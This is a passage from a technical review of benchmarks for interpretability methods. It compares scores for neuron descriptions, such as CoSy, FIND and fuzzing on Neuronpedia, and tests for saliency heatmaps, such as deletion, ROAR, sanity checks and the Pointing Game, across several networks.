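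Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on output units, for which the class name should be a correct description. Across four networks, the true class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen class name had 0.44 to 0.49. The MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for true names and close to 0 for random ones. Generated images activated the output units slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. For these units, at least, CoSy has a measured floor and ceiling, and most of the scales described so far don't have both.

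They then scored three describers on hidden units in the second-to-last layer. MILAN is a captioning model that writes free text about a unit's top images. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to match those images with a list of 20,000 common English words and the dataset's own labels. INVERT chooses the dataset label that best separates the unit's high activations from its low ones. The average AUCs over 50 units per network were:

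| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN is clearly the weakest of the three methods. Whether INVERT or CLIP-Dissect does better depends on the metric. INVERT leads or ties on AUC for five of the six networks, and CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD for five. Many of the AUC gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03, which is probably within the noise for 50 units. INVERT also chooses its labels by maximising an AUC, which Kopf and colleagues note may favour it.

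It is hard to tell whether MILAN's low scores are the fault of its descriptions or of the image generator used to test them. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", which an image generator struggles to turn into useful images. If a unit does respond to white areas, MILAN is right and the generator is at fault. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable in any case. That is a fair objection to "nothing" but less so to "white areas", which people understand easily.

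The same difficulty affects early layers. Every describer's scores fell towards the early layers of ResNet18, where MILAN and FALCON, another method based on CLIP, scored near 0.5. Early units often respond to simple patterns that have no name, so a low score there may mean only that the unit is hard to describe in English.

### LINE and searching for a high score

The best recent results on CoSy come from *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026). The method has no fixed vocabulary and does not use the unit's top photographs once it has started. It begins with a list of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. A language model takes the list with its scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then makes five images of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the method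 tries to generalise from the three best concepts, then uses the highest-scoring concept as the description. For one unit, the list started with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search produced "weightlifting".

LINE performs activation maximisation in words, using a language model's suggestions instead of a gradient. The images it generates along the way can serve as visualisations. On average, these images activated units more than DEXTER's did, but often less than DiffExplainer's. The search can miss concepts far from its starting labels. It failed on a unit for graduation attire, which the researchers attribute partly to the lack of a related class among those labels.

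LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 over six combinations of network and training data, with 100 units each. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84, INVERT 0.82, and DnD, which captions cropped images, 0.76. DnD's figure is too low because a bug in its original code affected its results on two of the six combinations.

LINE's lead on CoSy overstates how much better its descriptions are, because LINE optimises almost exactly what CoSy measures. LINE searches for words whose generated images activate the unit, and CoSy measures whether the description's generated images activate it. Both also use the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores dropped but stayed above those of the other methods. Some of the lead therefore came from the shared generator, and much of the rest was to be expected given what LINE optimises. VITAL had a similar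 advantage on FID.

More independent support comes from a small experiment that used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs and leave the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left artefacts, so this method works better as a check on single units than as a benchmark.

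The scores of the older methods also differ between the two papers. For the same layer of the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Kopf and colleagues report 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.96 for INVERT, while Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.87 and 0.88. Differences in the sample of units and in the setup can evidently change a score by 0.08, several times the gap between the two methods, so CoSy scores from different papers shouldn't be combined in one ranking.

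### Functions with a known description

CoSy can test a description of a hidden unit, but nobody knows what the best possible description of that unit would score. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, avoided this by building functions from a description, so that the correct answer exists before anyone starts looking. Their benchmark has over 2,000 functions, which take numbers or text as input instead of images:

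- 1,000 numeric functions, such as a straight line or a sine wave, some with added noise or an interval in which the values are random
- 1,000 functions on strings, such as reversing a word and then replacing a letter
- imitation units that return a value near 1 for words related to a topic, such as road transport, and near 0 for others
- relations such as country to capital, some with an exception, for instance that countries in Asia return "undefined"

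Sixty of the imitation units respond to either of two topics, much as the dog-car unit does. The researchers made the imitation units by instructing a language model, Vicuna, to judge whether a word belongs to a unit's topic. Across the 140 units with a single topic, the average response was 0.85 to words that people had listed as related and 0.08 to words from other topics. The known answer is therefore slightly imprecise, but far less so than for a real unit.

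A describer can run the function but can't see inside it. For numeric and string functions, the describer writes code, which the researchers run on test inputs. To score a verbal description, they give it to a second language model and ask which of three examples fits it, so a random guess is right a third of the time.

They tested four language models of the time in three conditions. In the first, the model chose its own inputs and experimented. In the second, it only saw ten ready-made examples, two of them related to the topic. In the third, it saw the examples and could then experiment. For the imitation units, the success rates were:

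| Describer | Own experiments | Ready-made examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-70b | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A score can depend heavily on the describer. With the same kind of examples, success ranged from 0.54 to 0.89 across describers. Changing the examples mattered about as much, since GPT-4's success rose from 0.56 to 0.89 when it was given ready-made examples instead of running its own experiments. A comparison between exemplars and synthetic images therefore needs the same describer for both. If one research group describes exemplars with a strong model and another describes synthetic images with a weak one, the difference between their scores is very weak evidence about how exemplars and synthetic images compare.

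The ready-made examples helped because the models began their own experiments with ordinary words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no use for identifying a unit for arachnids or *The New York Times*. But the people who compiled the examples already knew the topic. A researcher who looks up top photographs has no such help and depends on what the dataset contains.

#### Typical errors

Even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions usually captured the overall behaviour but missed local detail, such as a small interval with corrupted values or an exception for one continent.

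Some errors came from misreading evidence that the agent had already collected. One numeric function falls from 9.7 to 0.7 in a smooth step between about 3 and 8. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50 and got 8.05 at 5 and 1.23 at 7, but reported that the function falls between −6 and 0. The road transport unit returned 0.98 for "car" and 0.13 for "train", but GPT-4 described it as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which is close but includes trains.

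Descriptions with such errors can still score well on the test. GPT-4 succeeded on string functions 82% of the time when another model judged its verbal descriptions, but only 23% of the time when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly. A vague description is often enough for the judge to pick the right example out of three. For relations with an exception, only two of the ten test questions concern the exception, so the judge can still answer the other eight correctly from a description that omits it.

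Models have become much stronger since 2023, so current ones may exceed these success rates. The pattern of errors is more likely to last, because a describer given a few examples will always detect broad behaviour more easily than a rare exception.

#### Synthetic units for images

The same research group extended the idea to vision. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built synthetic units around a detector that can find whatever a text names, so the text is the unit's correct description. They used these units to test MAIA, an agent that combines a vision-language model with tools for finding the photographs that activate a unit most and for generating and editing images. MAIA can therefore change one thing in an image at a time, which isn't possible with a set of exemplars alone. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated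 interpretability in AI models* describes an experiment in which adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised a unit's activation.

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts for both the synthetic units and units from several trained networks. For the trained networks, where no correct description exists, they measured how well the descriptions predicted activations on new images.

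Synthetic units provide the direct test that planted triggers can't, because the whole unit is known and not just one cause of an output. They are less realistic, though, because the benchmark makers built each function from a short English description, so a correct one always exists. Good results show that a method can find such a description when there is one, but not what it does when there isn't. It might report failure, or it might produce something plausible like "white areas".

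### Precision, recall and a unit for dalmatians

The scores so far use different formulas, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) were the first to test and compare systematically, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They start by writing 19 earlier methods in one form, which uses two lists of numbers for the same set of images. The first list holds the unit's activation for each image. The second holds how far the description applies to each image, according to human labels, a program or the prompt of an image generator. Every score is a formula for how well the two lists agree.

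Two of the formulas need careful definition, because authors use the names in opposite ways. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activation:

recall = share of the activating images to which the description applies

precision = share of the images to which the description applies that activate the unit

Authors who treat the unit as a detector for the concept swap precision and recall. Gale and colleagues, for example, define "precision" as the share of a unit's top 60 photographs that belong to one class, which is recall in the convention used here.

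Suppose a unit activates for all 100 dalmatians in a dataset and for none of its 900 other dogs. The description "dog" applies to every activating image, so its recall is 100/100 = 1. It applies to 1,000 images in total, of which only 100 activate the unit, so its precision is 100/1,000 = 0.1, and predicting activation for every dog would be wrong 90% of the time.

A study that shows people only the top images can't detect this. All of the images are dalmatians, so raters correctly agree that "dog" describes them, and they never see the 900 dogs that would prove the description wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this is perhaps the most common way to evaluate descriptions, and that it in effect measures only recall. Network Dissection's human raters did roughly this when they judged highlighted patches, although its main score, IoU, doesn't have the problem.

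To see how other formulas behave, add 9,000 photographs without dogs, none of which activates the unit, and let half of the dalmatians be puppies. "Dog" is then too general and "dalmatian puppy" too specific:

| Score | dalmatian | dog | dalmatian puppy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
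| AUC | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CoSy's AUC | 1 | 0.55 | 0.998 |

Ordinary AUC starts from the unit. It is the chance that the description fits a random activating image better than a random inactive one, with ties counted as half. CoSy's AUC starts from the description, and is the chance that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random other image. (The value for "dog" assumes that the generator draws all breeds in proportion. If it drew a dalmatian every time, the score would be 1.)

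Ordinary AUC barely penalises "dog" for being too general, and CoSy's AUC barely penalises "dalmatian puppy" for being too specific. Accuracy barely penalises either error, because most images neither activate the unit nor fit the description, and these count as correct even when the description is wrong. If there were 99,000 photographs without dogs instead of 9,000, "dog" would reach an accuracy of 0.99 and an AUC of nearly 1, but its IoU would still be 0.10 and its correlation about 0.3.

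Oikarinen and colleagues classify the Tübingen prediction test as close to an ordinary AUC, which means that participants can score highly even if their idea of the unit is far too broad. In the example, a participant who believes that the unit responds to dogs would choose correctly between a dalmatian and a random inactive photograph 95% of the time, failing only when the other photograph also shows a dog.

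### Which formulas notice a wrong description

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into general tests. In the *missing labels test*, they delete a random half of the positive entries from a correct description's list, which makes the description too specific. In the *extra labels test*, they add random positive entries until there are twice as many, which makes it too general. A usable formula should give a lower score in both cases. A formula passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. These versions covered real units in vision and language models, as well as ideal units that match a concept perfectly.

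Only five of the 18 formulas passed:

- *Passed both tests*: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall), F1 (which combines precision and recall in one number) and IoU
- *Failed on descriptions that are too specific*: precision, MAD, CoSy's AUC and one form of balanced accuracy
- *Failed on descriptions that are too general*: recall, ordinary AUC, the other form of balanced accuracy, and correlation when half of the test inputs come from the top of the activation range
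- *Failed both*: accuracy and rank correlation

Results for the remaining two were inconclusive. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, for any unit. Most of the other failures are related to how rarely a unit activates. For ideal units that activate on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall gave lower scores when extra labels were added, but the drop shrank towards zero for rarer units. Sparse autoencoder outputs, which researchers now score most often, are rare by design, so a bad formula does the most damage there.

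The researchers describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and they added a second comparison on units with a known concept, mainly output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a description and measured how reliably the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random scores would give about 0. Correlation got 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision had failed a test but got 0.80, close to IoU, possibly because many of the wrong descriptions named something entirely different, which any sensible formula can reject. Correlation seems the safest default, since cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations.

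For output units, this comparison assumes that the class name fully describes what the unit responds to. That assumption can be wrong, since a planted trigger can also activate the unit. Deleting and adding random labels depends less on the assumption, because half of a roughly correct description should still be worse than all of it.

#### What this means for CoSy

Both of CoSy's formulas fail the missing labels test. For example, the dog-car unit gives 0.8 for a dog, 0.7 for a car and 0 for anything else. If 1% of the control photographs show dogs and 1% show cars, the description "dog" gets an AUC of 0.995 and "car" gets 0.985. Both scores are almost perfect, although each description leaves out half of what the unit responds to.

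Oikarinen and colleagues give a reason for CoSy's choice of formula. A generated image certainly shows the concept, but nobody has checked which control photographs also show it, so the control set is always missing labels. CoSy's formula tolerates missing labels, whereas correlation or IoU would give a correct description, such as "dog", a lower score because of unlabelled dogs in the control photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with existing photographs, then combining the two. CoSy's scores are best read as the precision half of such a test.

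*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes features of language models by several concepts instead of one. It scores the descriptions with an adapted version of CoSy that generates ten short texts per description and uses 1,000 control texts. Listing several concepts is a sensible way to describe polysemantic units, but an AUC for each concept still can't show whether the list is complete.

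Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report a correlation next to their CoSy scores. For every photograph in a dataset, a vision-language model called SigLIP measures how similar the picture is to the description, and they correlate this similarity with the unit's activation. Their table gives the correlations in tenths. Converted to ordinary units, with an extra column of averages that leaves out the two vision transformers affected by DnD's bug, the results are:

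| Describer | CoSy's AUC | Correlation, all six networks | Correlation, four ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.033 |

LINE ranks first overall, as the researchers report, and changing its image generator made no real difference to its correlation. They conclude that its success is not an artefact of CoSy. LINE clearly leads DnD in AUC overall, but DnD is slightly ahead on the four ResNets. DnD's broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures", seem to suit a score that covers the whole dataset better than one that covers only the concept's own images.

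The size of the correlations matters more than their order. For descriptions with an average AUC of 0.95, a correlation of 0.047 means that similarity to the description accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. In the dalmatian example, even the badly wrong description "dog" had a correlation of 0.30. Part of the shortfall must come from SigLIP, whose similarities are much noisier than true labels, and part from the many small differences in activation among photographs that have nothing to do with the concept. Scoring output units against their own class names this way would show how high the correlation can realistically go. Without that comparison, the safest reading is that these descriptions name something that activates the unit strongly but predict very little about its response to an ordinary photograph. People in the Tübingen experiments also had trouble predicting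 responses once the photographs no longer came from the extremes of activation.

### Scoring without reading the description

A scoring formula can pass every test and still give misleading scores if the test items reveal the answer. In the October 2026 preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen found such items in widely used data for language models.

Most of the data come from Neuronpedia, a public site that stores descriptions of sparse autoencoder features with their scores. In one of its tests, called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a snippet of text in which some tokens (words or pieces of words) are marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen randomly sampled 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The snippets that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of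 them that activation falls on the ninth token, which is then nearly always marked. In snippets that don't activate the feature, the ninth token is almost never marked.

A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on activating and non-activating snippets, so guessing gives 0.5. Another rule, which only counts the marks, reached 0.969. The language models that were given the descriptions reached 0.838.

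The site doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code. The result for the ninth token depends partly on this reconstruction. If the marks in the non-activating snippets were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on the reconstructed positions and is enough to support the conclusion.

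Other datasets also contain cues that give away the answers. Delphi, the system that made such scoring cheap, currently marks the same position in every non-activating snippet, and a rule based on that position reached 0.978. Delphi also takes 10 of each feature's 50 test snippets from the set shown to the describer, although Oikarinen and colleagues stress that the two sets should be separate. In the data that OpenAI released in 2023, the five texts that activate a unit most come first. Predicting activity on those five and nothing elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this cue, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data.

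The finding shows that a high score doesn't prove that anyone used the description. It doesn't show that the language models relied on the central mark, which they rarely followed in the few snippets where it conflicted with the right answer. Chen also tested whether the cue changes which features look well described, using a commercial scoring model called Jev and 49 features. Scores on the stored snippets and on text cut at random positions ranked the features similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73). The average score was 0.478 on the stored snippets and 0.331 on the randomly cut text, although the two sets also differed in length and composition. Published rankings of features may well still hold, but the absolute scores look less reliable.

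A trained scorer is more likely than an untrained one to predict activations without relying on the description. When Chen trained a small network on the stored snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature, a version that received no description achieved 83% of the full version's score.

Chen proposes cutting snippets at random positions, marking non-activating snippets in the same pattern as activating ones, and reporting alongside every score what the best rule that ignores the description achieves. He built the randomly cut snippets but not the matched marks. On those snippets, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 when it received descriptions of the wrong features, which is good evidence that it had been using the descriptions. The best description-free rule provides a measured floor for scores, which is near 0.98 on Neuronpedia's data rather than the usually assumed 0.5.

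Chen did not study vision networks, but the same kind of cue could exist there. In CoSy, the concept images are generated and the control images are photographs, so a unit that responds to the smooth look of generated pictures would get a high score for any description. Kopf and colleagues' test with random class names rules this out for the output units they tested, since the random names scored slightly below 0.5. Hidden units could easily be checked by giving each unit another unit's description, or by using generated images of unrelated things as the control set.

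## Benchmarks for heatmaps of single decisions

Researchers can test a description of a unit on new photographs, but a heatmap of one husky photograph applies only to that photograph, so they have to test it on the same image. They have worked on such tests since at least 2015. The results also matter for visualising units, because VITAL's pictures of inner units rely on a heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

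### Removing regions in order of importance

If a heatmap is right about which regions raised the husky score, covering those regions should lower the score quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this idea into a deletion test:

1. Divide the photograph into small squares and rank them by their values in the heatmap.
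2. Fill the top-ranked square with random colours and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next square, keeping the earlier ones covered, and continue for a set number of steps.
4. Average how far the score has fallen.

If f is the class score, x₀ the intact photograph and x_k the photograph after k squares, then

average fall = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ (f(x₀) − f(x_k)), summed from k = 0 to L

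Suppose the score starts at 0.9, and removing three squares in one heatmap's order lowers it to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.1. Including the zero at the start, the falls from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.45. Another heatmap's order lowers the score to 0.8, 0.4 and then 0.1, for an average fall of 0.35. Both orders end at 0.1 and may well have removed the same three squares, but the first heatmap ranked the most influential square first.

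Samek and colleagues removed 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of the image, from each photograph, using 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets. They compared LRP with deconvolution and plain gradient maps, using a random order of squares as the baseline. LRP did best on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On one dataset, whose photographs differed from those the network was trained on, gradient maps did worse than the random order.

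All five researchers had helped to develop LRP. They argue that the test doesn't share LRP's assumptions, and they used LRP's published settings instead of tuning it for the comparison. The best possible score on the test is also unknown, because nobody can try every possible order of 100 squares.

### Retraining after removal

A photograph full of coloured noise looks like nothing in the training data, so the husky score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the network has lost its evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.53%, so the remaining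 10% of the pixels evidently contain most of what a network needs.

The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark takes every training and test photograph, removes the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest, trains a new network from scratch on the modified photographs, and measures its accuracy. Better heatmaps should cause a larger drop in accuracy. The benchmark requires a lot of computation, because the researchers made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

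Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, all popular methods, did worse than removing pixels at random on all three datasets and at every fraction removed. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of the photograph, was no better than random either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

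The result for the first three methods is less bad than it sounds. All three moved slightly above random when the researchers squared single maps, so that strongly negative values also counted as important. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out another problem with the test, that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a gradient map follows the outline of a husky, removing its top pixels leaves a grey outline of the dog. Random removal leaves no such outline, so a heatmap could score worse than random because it located the dog correctly.

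#### A different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain. Suppose the original network recognises huskies only by their ears. A perfect heatmap marks the ears, but a new network trained without ears can learn to use the muzzle, so accuracy hardly falls. A heatmap that marked the whole dog would do much better on ROAR, although the original network ignored most of the dog. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

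An experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows the difference that retraining makes. They made artificial data with 16 features. Four contained a faint signal of the class, and all 16 contained the same strong noise in different proportions. They trained a linear model and then removed the 12 features without a signal first, which they considered the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but held until all 12 were gone when they retrained the model. They concluded that the early fall was misleading.

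But the original model probably did depend on those 12 features. They contain no information about the class by themselves, but they show the size of the disturbance, which the model can subtract from the four features that carry the signal. A retrained model can remove the disturbance using only those four. If so, the test without retraining correctly identified what the original model used, while ROAR correctly showed where the information lies.

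#### An advantage for smooth maps

ROAR also seems to favour blurred heatmaps. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, so removing scattered pixels destroys less information than removing solid patches. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, which matched them once its maps were smoothed. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. The bias may explain part of the lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects.

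### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran a more basic test of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also trained a network on photographs with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A heatmap that explains how a network recognises huskies should change greatly in both cases.

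Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by their effect on the class score and sums them into one coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomised, and still looked like clean drawings of the object. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back to the pixels, and the result resembles the output of an edge detector.

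Later researchers disputed how much a failed sanity check reveals about a method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the result. If a photograph contains one prominent object on a plain background, any heatmap has little else to mark, whatever the model's weights. Using tasks they designed, they showed that some of the original conclusions may be due to the original tasks rather than the methods.

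Binder and colleagues (2023) object to using these checks to rank methods. Channels with large activations in the early layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random, so a correct heatmap should change only partly. Heatmaps of pure noise do very well on the checks because the noise before randomisation is unrelated to the noise after it. Several of these researchers had developed LRP, and they were partly responding to the fact that the checks and the deletion tests rank methods differently.

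These objections weaken the checks as a scale, but the checks still have a narrower use. If randomising the layers that distinguish huskies from wolves leaves a heatmap unchanged, the heatmap can't show how those layers distinguish them. It may still correctly show which region those layers receive information from. Passing the checks proves even less, because noise also passes.

### Scenes and data with known relevant parts

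Computer-drawn scenes let researchers decide in advance which parts of an image a network must use. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek, pairs scenes of simple solids with questions such as "What colour is the small metal cube?" A network that answers reliably must use the cube, so the benchmark measures how much of the heatmap's total relevance falls on the cube, and what share of its highest-scoring pixels do. Questions that involve several objects are harder to score. To find the cube left of the sphere, a network also needs the sphere and may have to rule out other cubes, so there is more than one defensible choice of which objects the heatmap should highlight.

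*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) comes closer to measuring what a particular network uses. Its cartoon birds are built from separate parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, so researchers can redraw a bird without one part instead of covering it with a grey square, as an ordinary deletion test does. Suppose the class score is 0.9 for the whole bird, 0.3 without the beak and 0.8 without the tail. Removing the beak lowers this network's score much more, so the heatmap should highlight the beak more strongly than the tail. Another network might rely more on the tail, so the correct heatmap for the same bird would be different.

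The known answer is still incomplete when parts can replace each other. If the model can identify the bird from either the beak or the wings, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. Removing pairs of parts would reveal their importance.

Datasets with decoy features provide a known answer without using images. In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) built datasets of 1,000 examples in which a few features jointly determine the class and the rest are random decoys. In the simplest dataset, an example is positive if exactly one of two features is above 0.5, so neither feature predicts the class by itself. They added decoys up to a total of 2,048 features. The score is the share of the predictive features found among the top-ranked ones. A random ranking of 2,048 features, two of them predictive, would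 score about 0.1%.

The best methods were TreeSHAP, LassoNet and mRMR, the last of which uses statistics of the data and no neural network. Passemiers and colleagues conclude the methods based on neural networks are still far from reliable in this setting. The heatmaps may still represent the networks accurately, because a network trained on 1,000 examples with about 2,000 decoys may have learned to use decoys, and an accurate map would then mark them. The researchers also averaged the maps over many examples, so they tested a ranking for the whole dataset more than the explanation of any one decision.

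### Where the object is and what the network used

Real photographs have no such known answer, so researchers often use the position of the object instead. In the *Pointing Game*, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest value lies on the object, or in a box drawn around it. The score is quick to compute and easy to understand, but it measures how well the heatmap agrees with a human annotation of where the object is.

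Samek and colleagues write that a heatmap "is not a segmentation mask" and give the example of a handwritten 3. Marking the whole digit shows where it is but not why it isn't an 8. A useful heatmap would also mark the empty space on the left, where an 8 has strokes and a 3 doesn't. Likewise, if a network recognises huskies by the snow around them, the correct heatmap marks the snow, which counts as a miss in the Pointing Game. A method chosen for its high score would therefore be a poor choice for researchers looking for such shortcuts.

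A heatmap can also score well in the Pointing Game without using the network. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fixed blob in the middle of every image scores close to the maximum when the objects are large and centred. This finding counts against all high Pointing Game scores, including those of the heatmap method that the paper promotes.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

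Most of the older comparisons used convolutional networks. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compares 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers of different designs, using the same photographs and settings throughout. Eleven of the methods run on every network. Besides those described above, they include RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting scores, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to patches of the image. "Saliency" here means the absolute value of the plain gradient.

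The rankings transferred only weakly between networks. For the Pointing Game, the rank correlation averaged 0.35 across pairs of networks. It was 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention needs less computation. Grad-CAM came first or joint first on five of the eight networks, fifth on PVT-v2, and last on EfficientViT-B2, where it scored 0.55, below the 0.61 for a randomly placed point.

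It isn't clear why Grad-CAM fails there. Nishankar and colleagues checked that the network has a late layer with the usual grid of 7 by 7 positions, and suspect that the network's attention spreads information too evenly over those positions. The *HiLRP* paper, published a month later by some of the same researchers, says instead that the network has no such grid.

#### Two ways to measure position

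The Pointing Game has a floor of 0.61 here because the boxes cover more than half of the average photograph. The researchers therefore also measured, for six methods, the share of each heatmap's total that lies within the exact outline of the object. The floor for this measure is 0.18, the score of a uniform heatmap. On the Swin-B transformer, Grad-CAM scored 1.00 in the Pointing Game but 0.51 on this measure. On the floor-to-ceiling scale, those scores become 1 and (0.51 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.40. No method exceeded 0.60 on any network, though 1 may not be the right ceiling, since the background can contain useful evidence for a network's decision.

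Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM appears dominant largely because of the boxes. Their figures support this more for the size of Grad-CAM's scores than for its rank. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on four networks with boxes and on five with exact outlines, so their order hardly depends on which of the two is used.

#### Two scores that disagree

The order changes much more between scores that measure different properties. The *Faithfulness Estimate* removes pixels step by step and measures how closely the drops in the class score correlate with the heatmap values. *Max-Sensitivity* measures how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The table gives the best of the 11 methods on each score. The last column gives the rank correlation between the Pointing Game and the Faithfulness Estimate on the same network, calculated from the published results.

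| Network | Pointing Game | Faithfulness Estimate | Max-Sensitivity (most stable) | Correlation of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | RISE | RISE | −0.07 |
| Swin-B | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | Saliency | Grad-CAM | −0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | SmoothGrad | Saliency | Grad-CAM++ | −0.90 |
| MaxViT-S | Grad-CAM | Saliency | Grad-CAM | −0.53 |
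| MobileViT | Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ | RISE | Grad-CAM | −0.67 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Occlusion | RISE | RISE | 0.60 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Saliency | RISE | −0.49 |

The average correlation is −0.28, so a method that points well at objects tends, if anything, to do worse on the Faithfulness Estimate. On PVT-v2, the two rankings are almost exact opposites: SmoothGrad is first at pointing and last in faithfulness, and Saliency is the reverse. The ResNet-50 is the only model on which one method leads both rankings.

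Part of the disagreement may be noise, because the differences between methods on the Faithfulness Estimate fall just short of significance over all eight networks (p = 0.055 after correction for several tests). But noise would push the correlations towards zero rather than −0.90. The researchers also removed the sign from every heatmap before scoring it, so a region that lowers the husky score counts the same as one that raises it. This puts methods that distinguish the two at a disadvantage.

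A heatmap that never changes is perfectly stable, so stability alone isn't a sign of quality. Attention Rollout, which works on only one of these networks, had the best stability score, and its maps were nearly flat. Some averages also depend on a few extreme images. When the researchers repeated the measurement for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 with 100 images, the average was 18.1, the median 2.0 and the worst value 523.

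#### How many photographs?

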